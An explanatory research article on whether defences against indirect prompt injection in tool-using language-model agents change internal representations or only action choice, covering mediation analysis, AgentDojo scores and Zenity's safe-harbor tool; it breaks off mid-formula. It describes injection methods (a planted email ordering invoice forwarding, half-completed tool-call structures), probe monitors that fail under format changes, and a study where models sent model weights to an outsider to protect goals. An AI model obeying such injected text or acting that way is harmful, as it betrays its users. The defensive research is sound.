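# Do defences for tool-using language model agents change what the model represents or which action it chooses?

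## How a tool-using agent chooses its next action

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts by calling software functions. Companies use such agents to sort email, write software and book travel. The developer connects the model to tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment system. The model writes a structured request that names one of these tools, and ordinary code carries out the request and returns the result as text. Outsiders wrote much of the returned text, so an attacker can hide instructions in it, and the agent sometimes carries them out.

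Developers have built many defences against attacks on tool-using agents, and some sharply reduce the number that succeed, but it is often unclear why. A defence may change what the model represents, for instance so that it treats a sentence in an email as a stranger's text rather than an order from the user. Or it may leave that representation unchanged and affect only the later step, where the model chooses among the available actions. The attack fails in both cases, so they look the same from outside. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model gets from a prompt to a tool call.

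### One step of the loop

For example, a mail assistant might have two tools, `read_email` and `forward_email`. The user asks it to summarise today's unread mail. In one of the messages, a sender the user has never met instructs the assistant to forward all invoices to the sender's address.

Before the model runs, the software assembles one long text. It opens with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Then come the tool descriptions (each tool's name, purpose and arguments, with a template for writing a call) and the user's request. The model processes all of this and writes an output. If the output is a call to `read_email`, the software fetches the messages and appends them to the text, and the model runs again on the longer version. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary answer instead of a call. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape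 of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, count six steps in this loop, two of them optional: looking up documents in a database, and writing out some reasoning before the call. A more compact version comes from He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*:

A_t ~ π(· | H_t)

The context H_t at step t consists of the user's task and all earlier actions and tool results. The model π maps this context to a probability distribution over possible actions, and the agent samples its next action A_t from that distribution. Each tool call in A_t consists of a function name and its arguments.

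H_t is a single sequence in which only textual separators mark the boundary between the system prompt and user's request, which come from trusted parties, and the tool results, which do not. Wang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability entirely to the agent's lack of the isolated input channels that a conventional program has. By the second step of the mail example, the sequence contains both the request for a summary and the order to forward the invoices.

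Small differences in that sequence can change the action. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and inspect its internal states. A request to "write" a piece of code produced a tool call, but changing only that word to "discuss" produced plain text. Neutral requests led to a tool call with an average probability of 0.85, and requests with verbs like "discuss" with a probability of 0.004. The text around the request also mattered. When the researchers removed the template that shows how to format a call, the model almost stopped calling tools.

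### From text to the logit of a tool

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in a mid-sized open model such as Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector already there. The running total is the residual stream, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, define as the state that each attention and feed-forward block adds to. For token position t and layer ℓ:

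h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + attention output + feed-forward output

*MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer that displays these states as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Some of the test questions gave a city and asked for the capital of its state. From layer 7 onwards, the viewer showed the state's name in the city's column, and replacing it there with another state changed the answer to match in up to 92–98% of cases. The model does not use the state information at the position where it gives its answer, so it does not necessarily use information in the cell where that information is present.

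After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting score is that token's logit, written z. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. The ratio p_a / p_b equals exp(z_a − z_b), so a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The software then takes the token with the highest logit, or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

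As an invented example, suppose the mail assistant has just read the unread messages and has three possible continuations: starting the summary (logit 5), calling `forward_email` (logit 4) and calling `read_email` again (logit 1). Softmax gives them probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. If the stranger's line raises the logit of `forward_email` to 7, its probability rises to 88%. A defence could lower that logit again. Alternatively, the developer could add a tool with a safety label, such as one for reporting suspicious messages. If the new tool's logit is 9 and the others don't change, the probability of `forward_email` falls to 12%, although its own logit is still 7. A real tool description adds text to the prompt and may shift every logit, so this example shows only that a dangerous action can become rare without its own logit falling.

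Gong and colleagues found that the token that opens a tool call had an average logit of 32.28 on "write" prompts and 25.11 on "discuss" prompts. If the other logits stayed the same, this gap of 7.17 would multiply the odds of a call by about 1,300. For a choice between two tools, researchers often report the margin, which is one tool's logit minus the other's, and count a change of sign as a changed choice. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) score their tool-choice tests this way in *Readable Before Actionable*.

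### The decision position

The decision position is the last token position before the model starts to write its next action. Gong and colleagues call it the "prediction position", Yu and colleagues call it the "pre-action token", and Wu and colleagues call it the last prompt token. It is the natural place to look for the choice, because the model produces the first token of the action from the vector there.

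The final-layer vector at the last prompt token produces only the next token, and a tool's name often has several. "The logit of a tool" is therefore shorthand for the logit of the first token that distinguishes the tool's name from the alternatives. Wu and colleagues found that editing this vector could turn many tool calls into others, but the edits were limited when they tested four tools whose names all began with "get". They could never turn `get_weather` into `get_news`, because the model would write "get" either way and computed the rest of the name at later positions. The model produces the tool's arguments even later. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar measurement for commands that move files. At the last layer, the state at the last prompt token affected only the command word "mv", and the states at the command's own tokens affected only the file name. In Qwen3-8B,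 the command word accounted for 27% of the measured effect and the file name for 73%.

In the mail example, the assistant chooses to forward something at the decision position, and the stranger's address appears several tokens later. If the user had asked the assistant to forward an invoice to an accountant, an attacker could leave the tool alone and change only the recipient. This is what He and colleagues call a data-flow attack, in contrast to a control-flow attack, which requires a tool that the user's task does not. A study that looks only at the first token of the action would probably miss a data-flow attack.

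When an agent writes out its reasoning before acting, part of the choice may be in the written text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that intervening on the reasoning text strongly affected the action, but pushing the internal states of the last reasoning tokens towards a target action succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push.

### Injection attacks and how researchers score them

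The stranger's email is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, without changing the user's prompt. CAISI, the AI centre within the US standards agency NIST, also calls this agent hijacking.

The usual scores come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with simulated email, Slack, banking and travel tools. Its first version paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Evaluating a defence requires both scores, because an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero.

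*Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default system prompt and found an attack success rate of zero, but according to the logs, the agent had often put off financial actions because their details were incomplete. The experimenters switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. They also counted success in two ways. The strict count requires the attacker's exact goal with the right arguments, while the relaxed count also includes failed attempts. The relaxed count is arguably the better measure of what the model chose, because an agent that tries to forward the invoices but mistypes the address has still made the harmful choice.

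Prompt injection succeeds much less often than it did in 2024, when an injected message that addressed both user and model by name worked against GPT-4o in 47.7% of AgentDojo cases. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and an attempt counted as a success only if the agent both took the harmful action and kept it hidden. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in one benchmark, and never in 129 browser scenarios. These figures are not directly comparable, since one is a rate per attempt and another is a rate after 15 attempts. They also come mostly from models whose internals outsiders cannot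 inspect, while studies that examine internals use much smaller open-weight models, which are often easier to attack.

### Where defences act

Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defences and sorted them into three levels: text (18 papers), model (7) and execution (16). A finer division by where each defence acts is more useful for asking what changes inside the model.

Some defences change the text in the model's context. A developer can wrap tool results in special delimiters and tell the model to ignore instructions inside them, repeat the user's request after every tool result, or run a detector that removes suspicious passages. Other defences change which tools the model can use. In the tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the model picks the tools it needs for the task before seeing any untrusted data. An assistant asked to summarise mail keeps `read_email` and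 loses `forward_email`, so it has no tool for carrying out the stranger's instruction. The filter lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It cannot help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases.

A third group changes the weights, the model's learned parameters. StruQ and SecAlign, two widely tested examples, fine-tune a model to ignore instructions placed in data. A fourth group changes the activations, the model's internal states, while the model runs. *CounterSteer* (2026) applies this method, called steering, to indirect prompt injection.

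In the remaining defences, the model proposes a call and separate code outside the model decides whether to execute it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) lists several, including Progent, which enforces programmable privileges over tool calls, and FIDES, which tracks labels for confidentiality and integrity. CaMeL partly belongs to this group. It derives the permitted flow of control and data from the user's trusted request and enforces the resulting policy at each call. It solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

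*LivePI* (2026) points out that an outside gate acts at the moment of the call, after the model has already processed the prompt. If the gate blocks `forward_email`, the model had still chosen that call, and the gate did not affect the internal processing that led to the choice. Many gates then write a refusal or a warning into the context, though, and that text can influence the next choice like any other text.

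Security researchers call some of these gates "action-level", a term that can cause confusion. For example, AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, is described as action-level causal attribution because it examines proposed calls instead of searching the incoming text for signs of an attack. When the mail assistant proposes to forward the invoices, AttriGuard runs the same model again with the same history of actions but with weakened tool results. An auxiliary model weakens them by turning any code-like structures into prose and rewriting commands in the third person, so that an order to forward invoices becomes a report that the text mentions forwarding invoices. If the second run does not propose an equivalent call, AttriGuard blocks the original one.

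AttriGuard does all of this without access to activations, and it does not measure what the model represented when it proposed the call. In an explanation of why a defence works, "action-level" means that the defence changed which actions were available, or how the model turned an unchanged representation of its situation into a choice. AttriGuard is action-level only in the security sense, which is that it checks proposed calls. Adding a tool to the prompt involves no such check, but its effect may well have an action-level explanation.

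### Why the cause of success matters

Why a defence works affects whether it will hold against attacks that its designers did not test. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave fine-tuned models two harmless exam questions in a single prompt. A Llama 3 model with StruQ refused 6% of the general-knowledge questions when they came first and 90% when they came second. Without StruQ, it refused 4% of those that came second. Attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to treat a late position as a sign of an attack. A model that follows this rule can score well against familiar attacks and still fail against an attacker who writes differently. When He and colleagues let an automated attacker adapt its messages over up to 200 tries per case, the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign,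 a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 1.6% to 24.6%.

The cause also matters to anyone who monitors a model's activations, usually with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from internal states. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, trained a probe to predict when a web agent would act on a page element that did not exist. It worked fairly well before the agent had written a single token, with an AUROC of 0.80 (the chance that it scores a random error above a random valid action). When they changed the format of the list of available actions from JSON to numbered markdown, but not the task, the probe's performance dropped substantially. Defences that add delimiters or rewrite the tool list make similar changes, so a monitor calibrated on the undefended agent may stop working on the defended one. The risk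 is greater when the defence changes the representation that the monitor reads.

Finally, knowing the cause helps a developer decide what to work on. If the mail assistant represents the stranger's line as an unauthorised instruction but forwards the invoices anyway, more training in spotting injections would address the wrong fault. The developer would do better to work on how recognition affects action, or on the alternatives the agent can choose from. If the assistant never represents the line as unauthorised, a safer tool on the list can still make it choose `forward_email` less often, but it has no internal signal for when to use that tool.

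## The two explanations as causal claims, and what each predicts

Suppose a developer adds a defence to the mail assistant, and the share of attacked runs in which it forwards the invoices falls from 63% to 11%. The representation-level and action-level explanations differ over how the defence produced that fall. A causal diagram with four variables makes the difference precise:

- D is the defence, either off (0) or on (1).
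- S is the situation representation, the part of the model's internal state that encodes facts such as "this request is harmful" or "this text is data, not an instruction".
- O is the set of available actions: the tools on the list, plus answering in plain text.
- C is the choice, the action that the model starts to write at the decision position.

With the user's task and the attacker's message held fixed, the defence can reach the choice by three routes:

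D → S → C

D → O → C

D → C

Under the representation-level explanation, the defence affects the choice mostly by changing S. Under the action-level explanation, S stays the same, and the defence changes either the options (D → O → C) or how strongly S influences the choice (D → C).

The design of a defence suggests how it works but does not establish it. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) includes two familiar defences among its baselines, Spotlighting and a tool filter. Spotlighting, which combines delimiters with a warning instruction, seems to be aimed at S. The tool filter is aimed at O, as is *SafeMCP* (2026), which prunes the tool list again at each step. But if the mail assistant already represented the email as a stranger's text, Spotlighting may work only because its instruction gives that fact more weight.

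The format in which a model must answer can affect its choice of action as much as the facts it is given. In one scenario from *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), the harmful action was to send proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider. The model almost always refused when asked to choose between "perform the action" and "refuse". When asked to state its next action in words or to make a tool call, it took the harmful action in all ten samples of each format. The conflict was the same in all three formats, but changing the format could also have changed how the model represented it.

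### Does the distinction collapse?

A model computes its choices in its activations, so a defence that changes the choice will nearly always change activations somewhere. One exception is the part of *MENTOR* (2026) that boosts the tokens of approved tool calls after the network has computed its logits. Hardly any defence would count as "action-level" if the term required every activation to stay the same.

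The two explanations differ over which of the model's representations a defence changes, and where in the network. If a defence makes an agent call a safe tool instead of `forward_email`, the agent must represent its choice differently late in the network. This is compatible with an action-level explanation as long as the model still encodes "a stranger wrote this order" as it did without the defence.

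Measures of overall similarity between activations therefore cannot determine which explanation is correct. If a defence moved a hypothetical activation vector of length 10 by 2 units along a perpendicular direction that encodes "malicious", the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors would still be 0.98, but the shift could be enough to reverse a probe's classification. Zenity Labs' *Enabling Safety in AI Agents via Choice Architecture* relies on this kind of similarity to conclude that a safety-labelled tool changes which action the model selects and not what it represents.

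A more technical form of the objection is harder to answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. If S can be defined as any function of the activations, a researcher could presumably find one version of S that the defence changed and another that it did not.

The remedy is to choose S before looking at the defence. A researcher can train a simple probe on the undefended agent, at layers and token positions chosen in advance, and vary the ordinary tools on the list so that the probe does not merely learn to recognise one particular list. Most current work already makes a similarly restrictive choice. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that classifies interpretability methods by the internal unit they study, finds that those units are mainly linear.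 Some states will still be hard to classify, such as "this call is forbidden", because it is partly a fact about the situation and partly a disposition to act.

### The same success rate with different odds

An invented example shows that the two explanations can predict different behaviour even when the attack success rate is the same. An undefended mail assistant has three options: a harmful call with logit 2.0, a call that serves the user's task with logit 1.0, and a refusal in text with logit 0.5. One defence adds a safe tool with logit 4.0 and leaves the other logits unchanged. Another keeps the same options and lowers the harmful call's logit to −0.6.

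| | Undefended | Safe tool added | Harmful logit lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful call | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Probability of task call | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Probability of text refusal | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Probability of safe tool | – | 0.82 | – |
| Odds, harmful call against task call | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

Both defences cut the probability of the harmful call to 0.11. The safe tool lowers the probability of every other option by the same factor, so the harmful call remains 2.7 times as likely as the task call. Lowering the harmful logit reduces that ratio to 0.2. It also serves the user much better, because the agent carries on with the task in more than half of the runs.

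The odds test compares this ratio with and without the defence, and needs no access to activations. For a closed model, an experimenter can run the same prompt many times and count the calls. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used a similar method to estimate the preferences of models whose logits were unavailable.

The prediction of constant odds comes from the theory of choice, where it is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Luce's model, each option i has a fixed strength v_i, and the probability of choosing it is v_i divided by the sum of the strengths of all available options. Adding an option changes the sum but not the ratio between the probabilities of two existing options. Softmax has the same form, with v_i = exp(z_i). But Buchanan and Foster point out that this guarantees constant odds only within a single prompt. The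 strengths themselves may change between prompts that offer different options.

They often do, since the description of a new tool can shift the logits. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured this effect in text classification. They took the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival, added one more label, and measured the odds again. In Jev, a commercial model built for such decisions, the log-odds typically moved by 0.20 to 0.52, even though some of the added labels received almost no probability. In an ordinary Qwen model with the options listed in its prompt, they moved by about 1, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports a similar test on two more models, and the odds changed in both.

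In the invented example, a shift of that size could turn odds of 2.7 into 1.0 or 7.4. Lowering the harmful logit moved the log-odds by 2.6, so the experimenter could still distinguish the two defences but could not detect a subtler difference. The experiment therefore needs a control with a neutral tool whose description is about as long as the safe tool's and has the same place on the list. Position matters because Rajput and colleagues found larger shifts when an added option that resembled an existing one came first. They also found that an option resembling the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer. A safe tool probably resembles a refusal more than a task call, which is a reason to measure the harmful call against the task call.

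Even with this control, the test cannot distinguish a change in the situation representation from a change in coupling. Suppose the harmful logit is 2.5 − w·s, where s is how strongly the model represents the request as harmful and w is the coupling. With s = 1 and w = 0.5, the logit is 2.0. A defence can lower it to −0.6 by raising s to 6.2 or by raising w to 3.1. Both changes produce the same probabilities and odds, so only measurements inside the model can show which quantity changed.

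### Splitting the effect into a direct and an indirect part

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for this kind of problem. In a standard example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect one through aspirin, the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally 2001) defines the direct effect as the change the drug would cause if each patient took the same amount of aspirin as they would have without the drug. This is difficult to measure in people because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

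With a neural network, a researcher can run both conditions on the same input. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in GPT-2 and other language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this effect passed through a neuron or attention head, they changed the word while holding that component at its original value. They also tried the reverse, keeping the original sentence but setting the component to the value it takes when the word is changed.

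For a defence, the mediator is S. Let Y(d, S_e) be the probability of the harmful call when the defence is in state d and the situation representation has the value it would take with the defence in state e. Suppose the undefended agent makes the harmful call with probability 0.63 and the defended agent with 0.11. In a third run, the experimenter leaves the defence on but restores the undefended situation representation, and the probability is 0.13. Then:

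Total effect = Y(1, S₁) − Y(0, S₀) = 0.11 − 0.63 = −0.52

Direct effect = Y(1, S₀) − Y(0, S₀) = 0.13 − 0.63 = −0.50

Indirect effect = Y(1, S₁) − Y(1, S₀) = 0.11 − 0.13 = −0.02

The direct effect covers every route that avoids S, including the one through the options. Restoring S undid only 0.02 of the 0.52 reduction, which favours the action-level explanation. If the third run had given 0.60, the indirect effect would have been −0.49, which would have favoured the representation-level explanation.

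Three runs can still mislead. The undefended agent with the defended situation representation, Y(0, S₁), is a fourth combination, and Pearl's own definition of the indirect effect uses it: Y(0, S₁) − Y(0, S₀). In a linear system the two versions agree. In a transformer they may not, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show. The gap between them is the interaction, which measures how far the mediator's effect depends on the rest of the model:

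Interaction = Y(1, S₁) − Y(0, S₁) − Y(1, S₀) + Y(0, S₀)

If the fourth run gives 0.60, the interaction is 0.01 and the conclusion stands. If it gives 0.20, the interaction is 0.41. The new situation representation would then have stopped most attacks by itself, but the defence also has another route that can stop them without it. Restoring S in the defended agent has little effect because the other route still works. An experimenter with only the first three runs would wrongly conclude that the change in S was unimportant.

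Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction was small when the two prompts were nearly the same and larger when they differed more. In a subject–verb agreement test, where the prompts differed by one word, GPT-2 small's attention heads ranked almost identically under the two versions of the indirect effect (a correlation of 0.996). When the task was choosing between names, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A defence that adds a paragraph of instructions or a new tool changes the prompt by much more than a word, so studies of defences should probably include all four runs.

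### What must hold for the split to be valid

The restored state has to contain the situation representation and little else. If the experimenter copies the whole residual-stream vector at the decision position, this also copies the choice representation, and the harmful call can return even if S played no part. Conversely, if the model stores the same fact at several token positions and the experimenter restores only one of them, the measured indirect effect is too small.

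The copied state must also come from the undefended agent under the same attack. The model may choose a safe tool only when it represents the email as malicious. Copying in a state from a harmless email would then bring back the harmful call, even though the defence never changed S. The experiment would therefore show that the defence depends on S, not that it works by changing S.

The patched model must also be in a state it could plausibly reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often break this condition and can activate pathways that are otherwise dormant. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models and confirmed that they stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. They then searched for the direction whose replacement changes the answer. On a pronoun task, 81–100% of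 the search's successes came mainly through planted pathways of the more easily detected kinds. The problem seems much rarer in unmodified models. By their main check, it affected at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and Pythia. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes of a restricted search on subject–verb agreement depended on unusual downstream activity.

The experimenter also has to decide where the direct route begins. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes cases in which a variable between the treatment and the mediator makes the direct effect impossible to define. A tool for reporting suspicious messages could create such a case, because reading its description may make the model more alert to these messages, and this alertness could affect both S and the choice. Whether the part of alertness's effect on the choice that bypasses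 S counts as direct depends on whether the direct route starts before or after the model reads the description.

Finally, an effect measured in one configuration may not carry over to another. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove for simplified networks that replacing one component at a time can miss interactions entirely, and they propose running the missing combinations. When they did this for two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Interactions can therefore be small in practice, but the extra runs were needed to show this.

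### Possibilities between and beside the two explanations

Changed coupling counts as action-level here because the model's view of its situation stays the same and only that view's influence on the choice changes, but it still deserves a separate test. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Says Block, Still Acts* that internal changes which strongly shifted a model's safety judgement barely affected its preferred action, while an explicit "BLOCK" cue in the prompt affected it strongly. A defence could therefore change the model's actions by making it write its judgement down, without improving the judgement.

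A defence can also change how the model represents the options. For example, the developer might add a warning to the description of `forward_email` that it sends data outside the company. The tools are the same and the email looks no more suspicious, but `forward_email` now looks riskier. Descriptions strongly influence which tool a model chooses, and *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites earlier work in which editing them raised a tool's use more than tenfold. Since S is unchanged, this also counts as an action-level change, although a probe for "danger" might respond to the warning and make it look as if S had changed.

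The defended agent may instead stop acting. In the softmax example, raising the logit of the text refusal from 0.5 to 4.0 also cuts the probability of the harmful call to 0.11, while the odds of the harmful call relative to the task call remain at 2.7. Constant odds therefore do not prove an action-level effect. The model might have newly recognised the attack and refused altogether, or it might have recognised nothing and become less willing to do anything.

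Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, show that an extra tool can easily have that second result. Six models answered 98.2% of simple factual questions correctly with no tools, but only 63.5% when given a tool that was related to the subject but useless for the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Without tools, for instance, it correctly identified an anemometer, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models were almost unaffected. None of these trials involved an attack, so a measurement of benign utility would reveal such a loss.

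### Predictions

The table shows the result each mechanism would produce if it accounted for the whole effect, though a real defence may combine several. The odds are for the harmful call against the task call, and where the defence adds a tool, they are compared with a neutral-tool control. The researcher trains the probe on the undefended agent and then freezes it, except for resetting its threshold on harmless runs. The reset matters because Chen and colleagues found that changing the prompt format could make a probe's old threshold useless even though the probe still ranked unsafe cases above safe ones. S₀ and S₁ are the agent's representations of the situation without and with the defence, under the same attack.

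| What the defence changes | Behaviour | Probe for the situation | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation representation | Odds fall, or refusals rise under attack; the effect survives changes to the tool list | Scores for attacked and harmless runs move further apart | Restoring S₀ brings the harmful call back; inserting S₁ into the undefended agent suppresses it |
| Available actions (action-level) | Odds stay about the same; the effect ends when the old tool list returns | Little change | Neither patch has much effect |
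| Coupling (action-level) | Odds fall; answers to direct questions about the message stay the same | Little change | Neither patch has much effect, but pushing S towards "harmless" moves the choice more than it did before the defence |
| Representation of the options (action-level) | Use of the reworded tool changes, even without an attack | Little change, unless the probe also responds to the tool's description | Restoring S₀ has little effect; restoring the states that encode the tool's description reverses the change |
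| General willingness to act | Task calls fall along with harmful calls, even without an attack | Little change | Restoring S₀ has little effect |

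## The safety-labelled tool that raised the question

In December 2025, Tomer Wetzler, a security researcher at Zenity Labs, gave a range of agents one extra tool and found that it stopped most of the attacks that had worked on them. Zenity Labs is the research group of Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents. Wetzler called the tool a "safe harbor" because an agent could use it instead of doing something harmful. Wetzler also measured a model's activations and concluded that the tool affects which action the model selects, not how it represents the attack. The behavioural tests show that the tool's safety label matters, but the activation measurements cannot rule out that the label works by changing how the model represents the attack.

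### Attacks that ask the model to finish a form

Agents often receive data in a structured format with named fields, such as JSON. In *Data-Structure Injection (DSI) in AI Agents*, published a month earlier, Wetzler described attacks that exploit such formats. The attacker supplies a partly completed structure, and the model fills in the rest because it has learned to continue text in the most likely way. If the agent's software then runs the result as a tool call, the attacker has influenced which tool the agent uses, what input the tool receives or which steps the agent follows. In the mail assistant's inbox, an ordinary injection would be an instruction to forward the invoices, while a structured one would look like a half-written call to `forward_email`.

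Wetzler then asked whether models recognise these inputs as attacks. *Modeling LLMs via Structured Self-Modeling (SSM)* reports tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Wetzler asked each model whether a request was safe and whether it would comply, then sent the request itself in a separate call that did not include the model's earlier answer. When Wetzler asked for malicious content in plain language, the models typically labelled the request unsafe, predicted that they would refuse, and refused. When the request used a structured format, they still labelled it unsafe but predicted that they would comply, and complied. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly about 90% of the time, Claude 3 Haiku 70% and Gemini 60%.

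These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model complied. A model that complied in 90% of runs could score 90% by always predicting compliance. The safety labels matter more to this question, but the models produced them only when prompted to. In the run where a model complied, it was not prompted to judge the request, so it may not have represented the request as unsafe.

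Wetzler took the result to mean that models detect the attack but have no way to act on it. A model that must complete a structure can't easily stop partway and refuse. Wetzler proposed giving it a safe way to complete the structure.

### How well the tool worked

The safe harbor tool's description presents it as the safe choice when the agent meets harmful content. The developer decides what happens when the agent calls it. In its product announcement, *Safe Harbor, an open source abort mission button for your AI agent*, Zenity suggests logging the event, stopping the workflow or passing the case to a person, which would make it a kind of escalation tool.

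Zenity Labs tested the safe tool in more than 7,000 runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In attacks designed to put unsafe content into a tool's arguments, the safe tool reduced the risk by up to 70%. When the attack supplied a malicious workflow and the agent had no other tools, the average reduction was about 70%, and the agent never called the safe tool on a harmless input. With several tools available, the reduction exceeded 95%, but the agent also called the safe tool on about 20% of harmless inputs.

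A false positive rate of 20% is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one request in 100 is an attack and the agent calls the safe tool on every attack, then out of 10,000 requests it would call the tool on 100 attacks and 1,980 harmless requests. About 95% of its calls would be false alarms. Wetzler therefore recommends combining the tool with other defences.

The agent called the safe tool at different rates on harmless and malicious inputs, so its choice must depend on something in the input and not only on a preference for tools with reassuring names. The agent may have represented the malicious inputs as harmful, as Wetzler believes. It may also have responded to their format, if the attacks were structured and the harmless prompts were in plain language. Wetzler describes the harmless prompts only as harmless, so both explanations remain possible.

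All of these figures concern structured inputs. Wetzler also ran 800 ordinary prompt injections, 200 on each of four leading models, against a system prompt that told the model to always answer "SAFE". None of them worked, so this test could not show whether a safe tool helps against attacks like the stranger's email in the mail example.

### The neutral-tool control

Wetzler compared three versions of the tool list to separate the effect of the safety label from the effect of adding any tool. The first contained only dangerous tools, the second added a neutral tool called `generic_action`, and the third replaced the neutral tool with a safety-labelled one called `literal_safe_tool`.

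| Tools available | Attacks prevented | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tools only | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Dangerous tools and a neutral tool | 81.3% | 18.7% |
| Dangerous tools and a safety-labelled tool | 98.7% | 1.3% |

The table gives the neutral tool's prevention rate as 81.3%, but elsewhere in the same post Zenity Labs gives it as about 0%. The 81.3% is the share of all runs in which the attack failed, and the attack failed in 80% of runs even without an added tool. The figure of about 0% apparently counts only the improvement over that baseline. By that measure, the neutral tool reduced successful attacks by about 7% (from 20.0% of runs to 18.7%) and the safety-labelled tool reduced them by about 93%.

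Wetzler does not state the number of runs. The smallest equal number per condition that produces all three percentages is 75, with 15, 14 and 1 successful attacks. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as that between 14 and 1 would arise by chance only about once in 1,800 experiments, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The result for the neutral tool is much less precise. It differs from the baseline by one run, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 percentage points worse to 14 points better. The evidence is weaker if the runs were not independent, which could be the case if the 75 runs were 15 attack inputs repeated five times each. Another test in the post used 15 attack inputs.

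Even so, the difference between the two added tools is large and hard to attribute to an extra option or a slightly longer prompt. It must come from the safety-labelled tool's name and description, unless the tools differed in some other way Wetzler did not mention, such as the length of their descriptions. Many studies compare a defended agent only with an undefended one, so they could not have shown this.

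### The activation comparison

Wetzler took the internal measurements on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 32 layers. The model processed a malicious input either with no tool, with the neutral tool or with the safety-labelled tool. Wetzler compared the activations using cosine similarity and relative distance. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, and is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Relative distance is the length of the difference between two vectors divided by the length of one of them.

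| Run compared with the run without an added tool | Cosine similarity | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety-labelled tool | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| With the neutral tool | 0.87 | 0.45 |

Wetzler called these activations "nearly identical" and reasoned that, since the two tools affected behaviour so differently, the defence could not work by changing what the model represents.

Both rows, however, compare a run that had an added tool with the run that had none. Neither compares the safety-labelled tool with the neutral one. Two towns can each be 30 kilometres from a third and lie side by side, or they can be 60 kilometres apart. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived the equivalent limits for vectors. If two vectors have similarities a and b to a third, their similarity c to each other must satisfy:

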